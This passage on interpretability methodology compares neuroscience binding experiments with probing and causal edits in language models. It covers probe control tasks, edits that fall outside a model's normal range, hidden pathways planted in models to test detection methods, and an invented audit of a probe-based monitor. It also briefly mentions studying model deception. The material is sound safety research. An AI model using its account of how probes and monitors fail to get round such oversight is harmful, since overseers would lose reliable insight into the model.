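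| Removing or inserting the signal | Mice detected synchronous and spread-out activity equally well | Yes; swapping binding IDs swaps the answers | Check that edits stay in the normal range and removals are complete |
| Predicting individual errors | Monkeys' judgements of motion varied with firing rates, not synchrony | Partly; place in a list predicts some errors | Compare nearly identical prompts |
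| Predicting how many objects fit | A 40 Hz cycle has room for only two to five groups | Researchers have measured limits, mostly in relation to model size | Predict the limit from how distinct the labels are |

### Adapting the tests

The text equivalent of Lamme and Spekreijse's figure-and-background test is to keep a word the same and change its role. But as in the test with doctors and lawyers, the vector at the first person mentioned in a sentence can't yet contain that person's role, so researchers have to read the vector at a later word.

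Inserting a signal is much easier in a model than in a brain. Shadlen and Movshon describe an experiment in which Kiper and colleagues tried this in people. They showed images divided into regions by the orientation of lines, and varied the relative timing of the lines. This had no detectable effect on how well people separated the regions, but the researchers could influence the timing of neurons only through the image, so the brain's own rhythm might have been unaffected. In a model, researchers can write a binding label directly into a vector.

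Error trials, in which an animal responds differently to the same image, are harder to reproduce in AI models. Shadlen and Movshon cite recordings by Britten and colleagues from monkeys that judged the overall direction of moving dots. Firing rates varied with the monkeys' judgements even when the display stayed the same. In a related experiment by Zohary and colleagues, synchrony was unrelated to performance. Judging the dots' overall direction requires combining motion across space, so the task resembles binding but is not a standard test of it.

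A language model that processes the same prompt twice has nearly the same activity each time. Its right and wrong answers therefore come from different prompts, and a difference in activity may reflect only a difference in the text. Researchers can reduce this problem by finding a change to one irrelevant word that makes a right answer wrong. They can then copy the supposed binding signal from the successful run into the failed one. If the answer becomes right, the signal did more than correlate with the error.

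Researchers could predict how many pairs a model can handle by measuring the distance between neighbouring order labels in lists of different lengths and calculating when the model should start to confuse them. They could then compare the prediction with the model's actual recall. Moving the labels further apart should raise the limit. If it doesn't, something else restricts the model's capacity.

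### What has no counterpart

The objections to synchrony based on conduction delays and chance coincidences don't apply to binding IDs. A transformer has no spikes, so it has no equivalent of a 3 ms delay between brain areas. An attention head reads vectors that the layer below has finished computing, so none of them can arrive too late.

Electrodes sample a tiny fraction of an animal's neurons, but researchers with access to a model's weights can record every activation, so they don't have to worry about having sampled the wrong ones. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in the test with doctors and lawyers, has 64 layers with 5,120 dimensions each, or 327,680 residual-stream values per token. With so many places to look, some probe will probably succeed by luck, so researchers need fresh data to confirm what they find.

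Even a real decoding success may mean little. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites recent mouse recordings in which many kinds of information can be decoded from areas all over the brain, including areas where no one has shown that the information affects behaviour.

Unlike anaesthetized cats, which couldn't report what they saw, a model can always answer a question. Researchers only have to put the question before the text, which they didn't do in the test with doctors and lawyers.

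The logic of a double dissociation carries over from brains to AI models. He et al. explain that if one lesion impairs task X but not task Y, and another impairs Y but not X, the two tasks probably depend on separate processes. Removing J-lens directions from Gemma-3-27B-IT impaired its answers to questions about roles more than questions about professions, which is half of a double dissociation. The other half would be a different removal that impairs answers about professions more. The location of brain damage doesn't carry over, since no layer of a transformer corresponds to the parietal cortex. Ablations are also precise and last for a single run, whereas strokes damage large, irregular areas and the brain can reorganize afterwards.

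### Reasoning length instead of reaction time

Treisman and Gelade used reaction times to test whether people bind the features of objects one object at a time. A standard transformer applies the same number of layers to every token, so the delay before a one-word answer doesn't depend on how hard the binding was. Researchers can instead find the first layer where the answer can be read from the model's activations, but this measure has only a few dozen possible values, one per layer.

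Models that reason in text before they answer provide a closer substitute, because they can write more for harder questions. Suppose a model searches a list of 20 messages for one from a contractor to a client, and writes 12 tokens about each message it checks. It writes 240 tokens if there is no such message, and an average of 12 × 21 / 2 = 126 if there is one and it stops on finding it. Each extra message should add twice as many tokens when the target is absent as when it is present, as in the search for the green T.

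The length of a model's output is a less direct measure than reaction time, because a model may write long answers by default or find the target before it starts writing. The text it writes also changes the task, because a note such as "sender: contractor" puts the role and the person next to each other.

Researchers can separate some of these effects by controlling the text. They can limit the model to 0, 50 or 200 reasoning tokens and see how accuracy changes. To test whether extra computation is enough, they can replace the reasoning with the same number of dots, as Haputhanthri and colleagues did in their pointing experiments. They could also swap "contractor" and "client" in the model's notes. If the answer switches too, the model is taking the roles from its notes.

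### Probes that do the work themselves

A powerful probe can learn a task even if the model hasn't. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this risk with a control task that has no linguistic content. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its score on the part-of-speech task minus its score on the control task.

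| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network probe could have reached its score largely by memorizing words. Considering selectivity can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes the word easier to identify.

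The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but control tasks have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method was the least selective of three when measured with control tasks, while its other experiments suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that success with random labels comes only from the probe. A representation that clearly identifies each word also makes it easier to learn an arbitrary label for that word.

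The control for a role probe could assign a random label to each pair of people. Testing the probe on people who weren't in the training data is a stronger safeguard, because the probe then can't rely on memorized labels.

Neither method detects a probe that computes the roles itself. A probe with attention has access to every word, so it can use "was" and "by" to parse the sentence. Researchers should therefore run the same probe on the word vectors that enter the first layer, and on a copy of the model with random weights. High accuracy in these tests would mean that the probe depends little on the trained model. He and colleagues suggest giving the probe the same form as the part of the network that normally reads the activity. That is impossible for most brain areas but feasible for a model whose weights are available.

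### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An intervention can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the kind of edit that Feng and Steinhardt used to swap binding IDs, and found that the edited vectors fell outside the model's natural distribution. This doesn't invalidate the swaps, because later layers may ignore the unusual part of the vector.

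Grant and colleagues constructed a small circuit in which a positive score means that an input belongs to class A. When they added the average difference between the classes to an input from class B, its score rose from 0 to 0.5, as expected. But the whole increase came from a unit that no natural input of either class activates.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether researchers could detect such cases in language models. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Liu and Chen then scored methods for detecting those interventions, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect detection.

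One common approach measures how far the edited vector is from natural ones. On a task about gendered pronouns, two such measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading edits tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses a third measure, Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal spread of activity, and flags values above 2. In Liu and Chen's tests, this measure scored from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the model and task.

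Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They held each later unit within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of range. When only the combination of values was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version helped in only some of these cases.

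They found almost no reliance on such out-of-range activity in the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on a grammar task depended on it. Those edits came from an automated search that was barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Researchers should therefore be especially careful with directions found by an optimizer.

### Removals that remove too little

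The usual way to test whether a model needs the information a probe reads is to delete the probe's direction and measure how much the model's accuracy drops. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction and then trained a new probe on the same layer. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 in one model and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another.

For example, a layer might store the same value twice, as (y, y), while a probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The model's accuracy collapses if it was using the first copy and doesn't change if it was using the second. In both cases y is still in the layer, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

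Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The representations that had looked irrelevant were essential. One of Jiang's tasks was to track the nesting depth of brackets, which Sharma and colleagues had found to be decodable but apparently unnecessary. A finding that a representation is unnecessary is convincing only if a new probe fails after the removal. Even then, the information could survive in a nonlinear form.

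Completely removing a signal can still have little effect if another mechanism takes over. This "self-repair" is among the reasons He and colleagues list for why changing a component may not have the expected result. It could easily occur in binding, because language models can retrieve an attribute by positional, lexical or reflexive routes. Suppose that removing either the positional or the lexical signal lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 60. Each can evidently compensate for the other, and a researcher who removed only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered much.

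### Lessons from a microprocessor

He et al. argue that interpretability should borrow David Marr's framework, which distinguishes three levels at which scientists can explain an information-processing system. They apply it to deception. At the computational level, researchers would define deception and establish when a model engages in it. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they would look for the units and attention heads involved. He et al. think that interpretability has concentrated on the implementation level and neglected the computational level.

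In the best examples from He and colleagues, careful study of behaviour guided the search for a mechanism. Experiments in the 1930s established that people locate sounds partly by the difference in arrival time between the two ears. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed a neural circuit that could measure this difference, which gave anatomists and physiologists something specific to look for. The binding experiments support the same approach. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could separate the three retrieval routes only because they first worked out what answer each would produce. The framework is harder to test, and He and colleagues acknowledge that neuroscientists disagree about which level to start from.

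Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, gave a reason to doubt the methods of neuroscience. They applied standard techniques from the field to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, but a naive researcher might have concluded from these results that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

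Other techniques were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Regions of the chip had their own rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording note that neuroscientists also ask whether synchrony in the brain is a by-product.

The processor differs from both a brain and a language model, and starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording accept that their lesions would have been more informative if they had isolated a single operation. Minimal pairs come close to isolating one, so the warning applies most strongly to researchers who record everything and then search for patterns. Jonas and Kording's main recommendation is to test methods on systems whose workings are already known, which is also the principle behind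 Liu and Chen's planted pathways.

Ideas have also moved from AI to neuroscience. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a form of sparse autoencoder that separates the responses of dopamine neurons into components for value and salience. Ba asks whether components found this way are the true ones, and the same question is open for the latents in language models.

### An audit from start to finish

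Suppose a company uses a language model to read its messages. Its rules forbid contractors to send clients the password but allow clients to send it to contractors. The company wants a monitor that reports which person the model represents as the sender. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor writes sentences in four forms.

| Sentence | First person's role | Use |
|---|---|---|
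| The contractor sent the client the password. | Sender | Training |
| The contractor was sent the password by the client. | Recipient | Training |
| It was the contractor that sent the client the password. | Sender | Testing |
| It was the contractor that the client sent the password to. | Recipient | Testing |

Each form also appears with the two people swapped, so the first form becomes "The client sent the contractor the password." The monitor is a linear probe that predicts whether the first person mentioned is the sender. The probe could do well on the training sentences just by detecting the word "by", but neither test form contains that word. The test sentences also use 100 new pairs of people. Each pair has a family of four sentences, one for each combination of form and order.

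Before running anything, the auditor sets a rule. The monitor passes only if it meets all five conditions:

1. After correction for guessing, the model names the right sender in all four sentences for at least 90% of families.
2. The probe is right on at least 90% of test sentences, and at least 20 percentage points more accurate than the same probe applied to the input word vectors or to a model with random weights.
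3. The auditor takes two sentences with the same people in the same order but opposite roles, and exchanges the part of the vector that the probe reads. The model's answer switches at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 10% for a random part of the same size.
4. At least 80% of those switches still occur when the auditor holds later units within their normal range.
5. When the model mistakes the recipient for the sender, the probe gives the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time.

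A model that always names the contractor, or always names the first person, gets only two of the four sentences in each family right, so it earns no credit. Random guessing gets all four right in 1/16 of families. If s is the share of families the model gets entirely right, the corrected score is (s − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16), so 94 families out of 100 give about 0.94. For the fifth condition, the auditor puts eight messages in each text to make the task harder and collects 60 errors.

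The rule doesn't require that removing the signal lower the model's accuracy, because a backup mechanism could compensate. If the model sometimes uses the backup instead, the fifth condition should reveal it.

The auditor first places the probe at the full stop, where the model has read the whole sentence.

| Measure | Required | Probe at the full stop | Probe at "password" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families right, corrected for guessing | At least 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
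| Probe accuracy | At least 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Lead over the better baseline | At least 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Answers switched by the exchange | At least 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Answers switched by a random exchange | At most 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Switches that remain within the normal range | At least 0.80 | Too few to test | 0.91 |
| Agreement with the model's errors | At least 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
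| Result | | Fail | Pass |

The probe at the full stop is the more accurate of the two, but it fails. The auditor checks whether the edit was too weak by copying the entire vector from the sentence with the opposite roles, a kind of control that Dawlah and colleagues propose for their own steering experiment. The answer still switches only 9% of the time, so the model must be getting the roles mainly from somewhere else. The model's errors also support this conclusion. When the model mistook the recipient for the sender, this probe usually gave the right answer, so the company would have missed the mistake by relying on it.

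The auditor then moves the probe to the word "password". In the stories about characters and drinks, models stored copies of the order labels at the drinks, so the transferred object is a reasonable place to look. By that word, the model has also processed enough text to determine the first person's role in all four forms. The auditor trains a new probe and tests it on 100 new families, because trying many positions on the same sentences would eventually lead to one passing by luck. The report to the company includes the failed attempt.

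The second probe passes, so the company can use it for messages about one person sending something to another, in texts of up to eight messages. The company would need to test the probe separately on "The contractor told the client where to find the password", which describes the same breach without the verb "sent".
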